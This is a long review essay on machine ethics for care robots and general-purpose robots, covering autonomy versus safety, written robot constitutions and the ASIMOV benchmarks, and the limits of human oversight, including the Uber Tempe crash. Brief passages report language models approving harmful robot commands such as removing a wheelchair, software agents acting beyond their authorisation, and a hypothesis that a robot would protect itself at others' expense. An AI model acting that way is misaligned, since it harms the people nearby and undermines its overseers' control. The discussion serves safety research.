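Van Wynsberghe had already proposed another approach, care-centred value-sensitive design, in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013). Engineers using value-sensitive design identify the values a technology will affect and take them into account from the start. Van Wynsberghe adapts the method to care by drawing on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who holds that good care requires attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person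 receives the care.

A design team using this method studies a particular practice in a particular place, such as lifting patients in a hospital ward. It asks how nurses and patients express those four elements in the practice now, and how each possible robot would change them. Van Wynsberghe compares a robot that lifts patients by itself with a powered suit that a nurse wears to lift them. Both spare the nurse's back. With the suit, the nurse still touches the patient and looks at her face, and can stop if the patient winces or changes her mind. Choosing the suit protects the patient's wishes and leaves no moral question for a machine to decide.

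Designers can also choose the values for a robot that works alone. ACCOMPANY (2014), a European project on robots for older people living at home, suggested six values to guide the robots, including safety, privacy and the user's autonomy, which means choosing one's own goals and how to pursue them. The project's philosophers argued that autonomy should come before even safety. A team that accepted this ranking might build a robot that warned its user about a steep staircase but did not block her way.

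This approach works best when patients want similar things or a nurse is present. The powered suit is no use to someone who lives alone and needs help at night. One patient may also welcome a robot's company while another finds it intrusive. A settings menu could handle many such differences, but users would have to know their preferences beforehand and remember to update them.

### Choices within safety limits

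Adam Poulsen and Oliver Burmeister (2019) argue that good care depends partly on decisions carers make as they get to know a person. They conclude that a care robot should be able to adjust to its user's values while it is working, but only within limits its designers have fixed for safety.

One example is an autonomous wheelchair. Sensors stop it whenever something is too close ahead. If its user becomes impatient, the wheelchair can let him take over the steering and speed, which gives him more independence. If he is about to hit something or someone, it locks him out of the controls and drives itself again. Poulsen considers letting him take over an ethical decision, and the sensors and the lock ordinary safety engineering. He would not let a surgical robot adapt in this way, because changing its behaviour in the middle of an operation could injure the patient.

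The arrangement resembles a monitor that overrules a robot's main controller, except that the wheelchair's monitor also overrules its user. Overruling him is easy to defend when he is about to run into somebody else, but harder when he is the only person at risk, for example because he wants to cross rough ground to see his garden. Poulsen always puts safety first, whereas ACCOMPANY's philosophers put autonomy first, so wheelchairs built on the two rankings would behave differently.

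Fossa's patient also shows that the compromise depends on what "safety" means. If it means only that the robot must not injure her, the robot is free to respect her refusal. If it includes protecting her from starvation, the robot has to keep feeding her, however well it has learned what she values. People still have to decide what counts as safety, and their decision determines whether she is fed before the robot makes any choice of its own.

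Their study of 102 people found a robot of this kind acceptable, and Poulsen says it also found the robot usable and sensitive to users' values. He suggests that such robots might also reduce psychological harm, and through it physical harm. That is plausible, since someone who feels ignored may stop cooperating with her care, but acceptability and usability are not measures of harm. The wheelchair also may not need moral reasoning, since a "manual" switch would give its user the same independence and the sensors would work the same way.

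### Objections to handing over care

Some critics object to using robots for care at all, whether or not the robots reason about ethics. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey worry that older people will have less human contact, lose privacy and control over their lives, and feel like objects when machines move them about. They also fear that robots designed to seem affectionate will deceive or infantilise their users. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* reports the same fears of deception and infantilisation.

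In later work, Amanda Sharkey argues that robots could either help or harm the dignity of the people they care for. A robot that helps a resident reach the toilet alone may spare them embarrassment, as caregivers interviewed in 2026 for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* also suggested. But the same robot could lower the resident's standing if staff used it to process residents faster. The effect on dignity therefore depends partly on how the care home uses the robot.

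Formosa and Ryan argue that a robot that pretends to have emotions need not be more deceptive than an actor, as long as people know at some level that it is pretending. They make an exception for young children, who may not understand the difference. The same exception would cover many people with dementia, who are among the most likely users of care robots. Rosas defends imitation differently, arguing that a person who fakes friendliness to hide bad intentions deserves blame, but a robot that imitates concern really is following principles meant to help. This answers the charge of malice, but a resident may still believe that the robot loves her when it does not. The Andersons think it wrong to fool vulnerable people in this way, and want robots to recognise people's feelings without pretending to have any.

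Isolation is a more practical concern. Formosa and Ryan accept that robots could give families and institutions an excuse to neglect lonely people, and see this as a reason for caution in care work. Poulsen and the Andersons stress the shortage of human carers. Even a robot that provides no companionship may leave a person better off if nobody would otherwise come, but a robot that replaces a nurse's daily visit may leave the person worse off, even if it does every physical task better than the nurse.

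Shannon Vallor is concerned about the carers. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she argues that people develop moral skills through practice, and that caring for others is an important part of that practice. A nurse learns from many patients how to tell whether someone who refuses care means it or is just having a bad morning. If machines take over the work, fewer people will learn this. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that practising moral judgment may be part of a good human life, which would be a reason to keep doing it even if machines did it better.

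Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates's complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says that people will always have other people to practise with. This overlooks the possibility that a particular skill, such as calming a frightened patient, could become rare even if general moral practice survives. Formosa and Ryan reply more cautiously that the danger depends on how much moral work people hand over. They accept it as a reason to use such robots carefully, but not as a reason never to build them.

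Vallor's argument also applies to robots that have no moral reasoning. Even if a lifting robot with fixed force limits is safe, it takes over a task in which nurses learn to read their patients, so they lose that practice. A robot that refers every refusal to a nurse would damage her skills less, because she would still have to make the difficult judgments. EthEl takes over some of those judgments by deciding which refusals are serious enough to report.

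### Evidence from robots in use

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and kept them longer. This is evidence against the fear that robots will simply replace staff. These homes also used physical restraints less, which matters for residents' liberty as well as their safety, and fewer of their residents had pressure sores. But well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused all of the improvement. We can also learn little from the results about people living at home, where a robot may be the only carer present.

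ElliQ is a talking companion robot for older people's homes. As of August 2026, it could keep track of a user's medicines, notify a caregiver if the user felt unwell, and offer to set up a call. It could not open or manage financial data, even if the user asked it to. ElliQ follows the design approach more closely than the Andersons' because its makers decided in advance to withhold financial access, and because it passes health worries on to a person. The limit on financial data may protect some users from fraud, but it also prevents competent users from getting the robot's help with their bills, even if they want it.

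In a representative German survey reported by the German Ethics Council, approval of care robots fell as the task became more intimate. Three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that would remind people to take medicine, eat or drink, and 65% approved of one that would help them up after a fall. The survey asked about an imaginary robot that worked perfectly, so it measured attitudes rather than experience.

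### A rule and a person to call

Rosas thinks that present healthcare robots need no moral reasoning, because a patient's needs and requests are facts that designers can program a robot to respond to. If a patient refuses to be lifted, for example, the robot stops. Only a robot that had to make a patient feel cared for, as a friend would, might need some moral reasoning, because it would have to balance the patient's feelings against the goals of treatment.

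The Andersons' systems partly support Rosas. MedEthEx's rule covers only 18 combinations of scores, so a hospital could print all the answers on a card. Their later eldercare robot bases its choices on ten perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. If each is either true or false, there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Engineers could run the principle on every one, have ethicists check the results, and give the robot the finished list. The robot would then behave exactly as before without representing any duty, which would make it an implicit ethical agent.

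The principle would still help the designers fill in cases that nobody has discussed, and the Andersons value it because the robot can cite it to justify what it does. A robot with only the list could explain its choices only if someone had written the reasons beside each entry. These are reasons to use moral principles in designing the robot, but they do not show that the robot must reason with them while it works.

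A rule and a person to call are enough for a robot to handle a clear refusal by a competent adult. The robot needs to detect the refusal, which takes good speech recognition and language understanding, and then stop. If the person's wishes are unclear, it can pause and contact a nurse. EthEl does something close to this, but it also works out how long to wait.

Deciding whether a patient is competent is often harder than recognising a refusal. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* considers robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking beyond what is normal for their age. It affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. A patient with this condition may understand a choice about lunch but not one about blood thinners, and may understand less in the evening than in the morning. A robot that calls a nurse after every refusal treats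 her as incompetent all day, but one that never calls may leave her in danger when she is confused.

Sometimes nobody will answer the robot's call. The patient can reduce this problem by saying, while her judgment is sound, what the robot should do if she refuses food or medicine and it cannot reach anyone. Her instructions would carry more authority than the designers' guess or the robot's own reasoning, but they will not settle every case. Suppose she asked for help with eating if she developed dementia, but now that she has it, she pushes the spoon away. Philosophers and families disagree about whether her earlier instruction or her present refusal should prevail. The Andersons would not let a robot act alone where experts disagree, so even on their view a person should decide whether to feed her.

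## General-purpose robots and the argument from unpredictability

Designers can settle a moral question in advance only if they foresee it. The makers of a lift door or a medicine reminder can anticipate nearly every situation the machine will encounter. A general-purpose robot is supposed to do many tasks in places not specified in advance, so it will encounter situations its makers never considered. For about twenty years, machine ethicists have argued that such robots will therefore need moral competence of their own.

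### Why AlphaGo needs no ethics

Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit gave an early version of the argument. They predict, in a passage that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, that "ethical subroutines" will become more important as machines work by themselves in more settings. Once a robot is complex enough, its engineers cannot predict what it will do in a situation it has not met before. They also cannot write an instruction for every such situation, because they cannot list them all. To avoid doing wrong in those situations, the robot has to recognise the wrong for itself.

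Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this argument assumes that such robots will exist and that people should put them where their unpredictability could hurt someone. Their counterexample is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its designers may not know where it will place its next stone, but this creates no moral problem because the program can only play Go. On this view, people should restrict a complex robot's surroundings, as engineers do when they fence off a factory arm.

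Two of the replies that Poulsen and colleagues collected object to the AlphaGo example. Neely doubts that restriction will work in the long run, since a robot that moves among people needs flexibility that AlphaGo does not. Rosas thinks the example shows a flaw in the original argument. AlphaGo is unpredictable but needs no ethics, so unpredictability alone cannot make ethics necessary. He thinks the need comes from the range of things a robot can learn about and act on. In his view, a robot that could learn about anything would learn how people come to harm, and if its makers then kept moral rules from it, he expects it would protect itself however much that harmed others. This assumes the robot has an interest in protecting itself, which its makers might not give it.

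Winfield rejects complexity as a special reason for building AMAs. He says all robots behave somewhat unpredictably because the world is unpredictable, especially when people are involved. Even a simple robot vacuum cleaner can behave unpredictably when it meets a cat. But a robot with a learned controller can also surprise its makers in a situation they did foresee. AIREC's learned controller, for example, threw a simulated patient. Moral competence would not obviously fix this second kind of unpredictability, because engineers who cannot predict how a robot will move may not be able to predict its moral judgments either. The Andersons answer that a learned ethical principle can guide all of a robot's behaviour, even in situations nobody anticipated, and they report seeing this in their own projects. However, their eldercare robot had only a few actions to choose from.

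People are unpredictable too, but society doesn't confine them all to settings as limited as a board game. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that society imprisons people who do serious wrong, and that most of us assume a stranger will not hurt us on purpose. Neely calls this a double standard. Society locks up only those who have broken its rules, so she asks why we should expect worse of a random machine. One answer is that we have long experience of strangers, who mostly share our fears and upbringing, but none of a new kind of robot. A robot could earn similar trust through a good record, as Waymo's cars have begun to do, but it would have to operate among people to build that record.

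### From an instruction to a movement

In 2018 the dispute was about machines that hardly existed, but robotics companies have since begun to build robots around vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produce movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, output movements as short strings of numbers, much as a language model outputs words. Each number, from 0 to 255, set one part of the next movement, such as how far the hand should rise or turn. After each small movement, the robot took a new picture and produced the next string.

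The company's current system divides the work between two models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes asking Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. A reasoning model plans the steps and sends them one at a time to a vision-language-action model, which controls the body. The reasoning model then uses the video to check whether each step has worked.

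No engineer wrote a program for watering cans. The robot's response comes from what the two models learned from very many examples, so it can attempt tasks that nobody prepared it for, and nobody can list everything it might do. It can also misjudge how a task is going. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report a test in which the reasoning model watched a task and had to say which fifth of it the robot had reached. It was right 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy.

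### Bleach in a lemonade bottle

Suppose somebody asks a home robot to tidy the cupboard under the sink. It finds a cracked bottle of bleach and pours the contents into an empty lemonade bottle. It moves slowly, spills nothing and stays two metres from everyone in the house, so a force limit and a distance monitor would not stop it. The next day a child drinks from the bottle. The robot's action was dangerous because bleach is poisonous and people expect a lemonade bottle to contain lemonade.

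Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term "semantic safety" for protection against hazards such as a robot putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on the setting. Picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think there are too many safety constraints like these to list, which is an engineering version of the complexity argument.

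The example of bleach in a lemonade bottle supports a weaker conclusion than the philosophers drew. Everyone agrees that bleach shouldn't be kept there, so the robot doesn't have to resolve a moral dispute to avoid the mistake. It has to know that bleach is poisonous and that people drink from such bottles, and it has to follow a rule against endangering them. Its owners could also lock the bleach away, although they would have to do the same with the knives, the medicines and anything else that a robot might misuse.

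### Rules in plain English

When an interviewer asked roboticists in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots, they replied that nobody could program laws written in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Sermanet and colleagues put a list of written rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of a model's prompt. Given a view of a scene and an instruction, the model then outputs whether the instruction would break any of the rules.

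The team generated most of their constitutions automatically. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices, then had one model suggest a dangerous addition and another draw it in. The first model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for a robot in the altered scene, along with rules to prevent the harmful ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The team combined many rules into constitutions that ranged from a few general principles to 306 lines of detailed advice.

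In another procedure, the model looks for cases where a rule goes wrong. For example, Asimov's first law, taken strictly, forbids a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open, even to save her life. The model generates such a case, amends the rule to allow for it, and repeats until it finds no more exceptions. The amended rules tend to become more general.

The team tested the results on ASIMOV, a benchmark it built from the altered photographs, injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and written dilemmas. A model scores a point when its verdict on an instruction matches the human one. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than the models scored with human-written rules or no rules.

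At 84.3%, the model still misjudges about one instruction in six. At that rate, a home robot given 200 instructions a day would misjudge about 31, either refusing something harmless or accepting something dangerous. The real error rate would probably be lower because the team deliberately made some questions hard, but the benchmark cannot show how much lower. Engineers demand far greater reliability from a robot's protective electronics. Sermanet and colleagues do not offer their constitutions for uses that need a safety guarantee. They propose putting the rules in a separate, guarded "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, but they did not build one.

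### What newer tests have found

Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark twice. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents the second version, which tests whether models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift. The new tests use video as well as text, and include the physical limits of particular robots. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, the results revealed three weaknesses. Models understood danger better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a given body. Small models that run on the robot itself also did worse than large ones in data centres, which matters because a robot about to drop a pan cannot wait for a distant server.

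The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with the new models in July 2026. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses to pass on unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *ARC* objects that passing such a test does not certify the whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. This gap is real, although *ARC* is not a neutral source, since it proposes additional layers to fill it. Hansen and Xu also report that their model stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and restarted it once the area was clear. An ordinary distance monitor can do this too, and engineers know how to certify one.

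Google DeepMind supplements the models' judgment with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier release, describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about hazards before acting to conventional collision avoidance. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the company's terms for the reasoning model, prohibits safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport, and use in any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property.

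This puts van Wynsberghe and Robbins's remedy into practice. The remedy will be hard to maintain if the robots succeed, because Parada presents the same family of models as a step towards useful robots in homes and workplaces. A humanoid that carries pans and crouches among toys could foreseeably hurt someone, so a strict reading of the terms might exclude many ordinary homes. Experts are still drafting the international standard that will cover humanoids, so it will not settle the matter soon.

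In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked several language models to judge possible tasks for a robot, including harmful ones. Every model approved at least one command that could do serious harm. Most approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, which a robot could do without exceeding any force limit. These models are now old, and the study tested only their answers, without a moving robot. Newer models may refuse more often in conversation, but the main finding of *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) is that a language model's refusals do not carry over when it controls a robot.

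In 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed that some of their software agents had done things they were not authorised to do, which is evidence that open-ended systems can be hard to contain even for the people who build them. These agents were not robots, and it is unclear from the incidents whether tighter restrictions, closer supervision or better moral judgment would have prevented them.

### A filter that interprets principles

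A model that checks a robot's commands against a constitution looks like a safety filter, because it sits between the planner and the motors and blocks some of the commands. It may also be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because a filter can represent moral considerations and use them to decide what to block.

In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model's output identifies this as a violation of the constitution's rule about dealing with hazards and suggests turning the stove off first. The model has applied a general principle to a situation the principle does not mention, which is close to what Moor describes. It might only be repeating what it learned in training and citing the rule afterwards. However, when the team told models to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution,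 they found that long, detailed constitutions made the models more resistant, so the written rules affected the verdicts at least in that test.

Under van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition, an AMA has to reason about more than safety. Some of the generated rules require this, such as those on respecting privacy and obtaining consent. ASIMOV measures whether people find an instruction desirable, which Sermanet and colleagues say is broader than whether it is safe. So a filter that contained only the rule about hazards might not be an AMA, but adding a rule about consent to the same model might make it one.

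How much moral judgment is left to the robot depends more on how general its rules are. One constitution tells the robot to keep its fingers out of small gaps. People have already made the moral judgment behind that rule, so the robot only has to check whether a gap is small. Another tells it to avoid causing "harm, distress, or confusion". If someone asks the robot to wake her husband, who has overslept, it has to decide whether startling him counts. People chose the value behind this rule but left part of the moral question to the robot.

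Specific rules keep moral judgment with people but cover only the situations those people foresaw. General rules can cover new situations, but they leave some of the judgment to the robot. This is a problem for the view that people can settle every moral question in advance, at least for a robot that has to work in unfamiliar homes. The robot could pause and ask a person when it is unsure how a rule applies, but only if it can detect that uncertainty.

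*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, predicts that research will move toward robots that reason about risk and values as part of their planning, instead of obeying constraints from outside. Such a robot would be a clearer case of an explicit ethical agent. It might also be harder to check, because people would have no separate list of rules to read and edit.

### Duties to act

Blocking bad commands has another limit, because a robot can do wrong without receiving any. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) studies a simulated robot that has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. The robot may knock people on the bridge into the river. Others fall in by accident and will drown unless the robot rescues them.

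Dargasz treats the duty not to push anyone as a constraint and the duty to rescue as a task. The robot can meet the constraint with a shield, a program that blocks any step that would cause a collision. A shield of this kind doesn't stop the robot from staying on the bank, because staying there breaks no rule against pushing. To carry out a rescue, the robot needs a reason to put down its parcel and the skill to reach the person in the water.

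Her robot derives its duties from simple rules. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them; if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. When the robot cannot fulfil both duties, it follows the one ranked higher. It learns these rules from a "moral judge", who tells it after a mistake which reason it overlooked. It then applies the rules wherever the same facts recur, and uses ordinary machine learning to work out its movements.

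The example shows that safety constraints that only block actions cannot capture every obligation. It does not show that the robot must reason about obligations, since designers could program the rescue as a fixed response, as with the pool robot. It also does not solve the problem of unforeseen situations. In Dargasz's illustration, a robot that has not yet learned that a drowning person matters continues with its delivery until the judge corrects it, by which time the person may be dead. Waymo's engineers similarly learned about school buses through correction after the fact.

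Whoever trains the robot also chooses its priorities. Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranked rescue above not pushing people might knock one person off the bridge to save another. Dargasz also suggests that this would arguably be sound reasoning, but many people would disagree.

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, make the effect of such rankings easy to calculate. In one of their 98 simulated dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people. The software can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push one bystander into its path. Its score is a weighted average of how well it satisfies two norms, one against causing harm by pushing someone and one in favour of fewer deaths. The first norm in the ranking has 200 times the weight of the second. Their formula gives these scores, where 1 is best:

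| Action | Deaths | Score if not pushing comes first | Score if fewer deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Pushing the bystander is the worst choice under one ranking and the best under the other. Rosen and colleagues report that standard safety methods, which train software agents to pursue a goal while keeping certain penalties below a limit, had important limitations in these dilemmas. This somewhat supports Dargasz's view that constraints are not enough, but we learn little from it about how often a kitchen robot would need anything more.

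### Acceptable misalignment

A robot that continues to learn after it leaves the factory is even harder to predict. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that set some of their own goals to acquire new skills. Their designers may not know what the robots will learn, what people will use them for or how their presence will change the places where they work. The designers cannot assign probabilities to possibilities they have not thought of, so testing imagined scenarios will not be enough.

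Van Lier and colleagues consider two ways of keeping such robots in line with human values, and think neither can succeed completely. The first is to build artificial moral agents, meaning machines that choose to be moral and that people can hold accountable. Moor would call these full ethical agents. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that engineers can build them, and add that an autonomous moral machine might not share our values. This objection does not apply to explicit ethical agents that lack consciousness.

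Those agents fall under the second approach, which is to teach or program values into the robot. Somebody must have the authority to choose the values. A short list will leave much open to interpretation, but a long one may contradict itself. People's values also change, and engineers may fail to convey all the exceptions that people take for granted. Some mistakes will therefore remain. Van Lier and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it as they learn more.

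They compare making a general-purpose robot safe to building a playground. A designer can't foresee everything a child will try, but can keep the climbing frame low, put soft ground under it and remove sharp edges. This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictable robots need moral judgment to be safe, because it shows how designers can limit harm without predicting each accident. The approach also fits the definition of safety that engineers already use.

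It is hard to be sure that the damage a robot can do is limited. Engineers can make a home robot light, slow and too weak to break a bone, and those limits will hold even in situations nobody imagined. But those limits will not stop the robot from pouring bleach into a lemonade bottle, which takes hardly any strength.

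## What human oversight can and cannot do

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would let robots work in morally charged situations as long as people make the moral decisions. When a robot faces a choice its designers did not anticipate, someone has to notice the choice, understand it and act before the robot does harm. The view that robots need only be safe therefore relies heavily on human oversight, meaning the arrangements for people to approve, monitor, interrupt or correct what a robot does.

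### Four forms of oversight

Under *approval before each action*, the robot proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Scheutz's home care robot, for example, may not give a painkiller until a remote supervisor agrees. A person still makes the moral decision, as the call handler does with Corti, but the patient remains in pain if no supervisor responds.

Under *supervision with power to stop*, the robot acts unless somebody intervenes. A nurse might stand beside a lifting robot with her hand near the stop button, or a safety driver might sit behind the wheel of a test car. The robot does not have to wait for permission, but it will continue a dangerous action if the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

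*Remote assistance on request* lets one person help many robots, because each robot calls only when it needs help. Waymo's taxis use it. However, the robot has to detect that it is in difficulty. A robot that does not recognize the danger of pouring bleach into a lemonade bottle will not call for help before doing so.

In *review afterwards*, people study what the robot did and then change the robot, as Waymo's engineers did after their cars drove past stopped school buses. This gives people time to think, but it comes too late for anyone the robot has already hurt.

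### Time to take over

Overseers need enough time to act. They must also be paying attention, have the right information, know what to do, and have the authority to do it. Time is the easiest of these to measure.

A human supervisor who reacts far too slowly to take over a car safely may still be quick enough to stop a hospital trolley. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres each second, so if a driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels about 70 metres first. Braking at 7 metres per second squared adds another 14 metres, so the driver cannot stop for anything less than about 84 metres away. A trolley moving at 1 metre per second would travel only 5 metres in five seconds.

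Five seconds is a realistic time for an unhurried driver to take over from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph and occasionally asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6 seconds when they had been reading. At 70 mph, the slowest driver's car would have travelled about 800 metres before the driver took over.

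Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take control. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment, and when they were not holding a phone or tablet.

A driver who takes back the wheel quickly may still drive badly. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked more and checked their mirrors less. Most of this research uses simulators, where participants know something is likely to happen. A commuter whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year may be slower to react.

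### Attention, skill and information

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied attention during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps for two hours. They had to press a key when it made a double jump, which happened 24 times an hour. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. A supervisor watching a reliable robot may wait weeks for a failure, with less reason to stay alert.

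*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why the weaknesses of human oversight are hard to fix through better design. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch a machine that rarely fails and deal with the failures its designers could not handle. People are bad at this kind of watching, and they get too little practice to handle the failures well. Improving the machine makes this worse, because the operator intervenes even less often.

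In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' handling of the controls was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. A robot's supervisor needs the same kinds of thinking, since their main task is to realise that something has gone wrong.

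Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer weighs more facts than a person can follow, and decides faster, the person cannot check the decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That may be enough when a robot lifts a patient, because a nurse can see the patient slipping. It is less useful for a remote supervisor who must approve a painkiller for someone she cannot examine.

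### The Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had a trained operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. Uber's operators were supposed to watch the road with their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The sequence below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

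| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
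| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay before braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software still could not brake hard, because its designers permitted hard braking only if it would prevent a collision, not if it would make one less severe. They relied on the operator to handle such emergencies.

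Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but separate track tests also supported the conclusion that the standard car would have avoided her or slowed considerably.

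Another safeguard had been a second employee in each car, but Uber withdrew that employee about five months before the crash, after giving operators a tablet that made it easier to record events. Uber also had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. The footage showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. According to the investigators, she was streaming a television programme.

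An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The investigators calculated that she could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend, when Herzberg first came into a driver's normal view. The average in the takeover studies was longer, at 2.7 seconds, but an operator already watching the road with a foot above the brake should be faster than most of their participants. Vasquez had also shown that she could respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

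NTSB investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. They noted that long distraction is a typical effect of supervising automation. Vasquez had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times.

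The law treated the operator and the company differently. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, *Fortune*, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, and argued that Uber shared the blame. The outcome is often cited as an example of blame falling on the nearest human operator.

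When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and allowed its own software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. These changes made operators more likely to notice a hazard and reduced the risk that someone would die if they missed one.

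### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so the company cannot rely on a person to brake. Its remote staff deal with less urgent problems, such as whether to leave a blocked lane or how to get through unexpected roadworks. The car sends a request, and a person looks at the situation and replies. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026) described most requests as multiple-choice questions. The software can reject the answer, and it does all the driving itself.

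Sims originally wrote in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that the cars switched control to remote drivers, but the article now carries a correction. He also noted that Tesla's robotaxis still had human monitors on board in early 2026, which is closer to the arrangement in Tempe.

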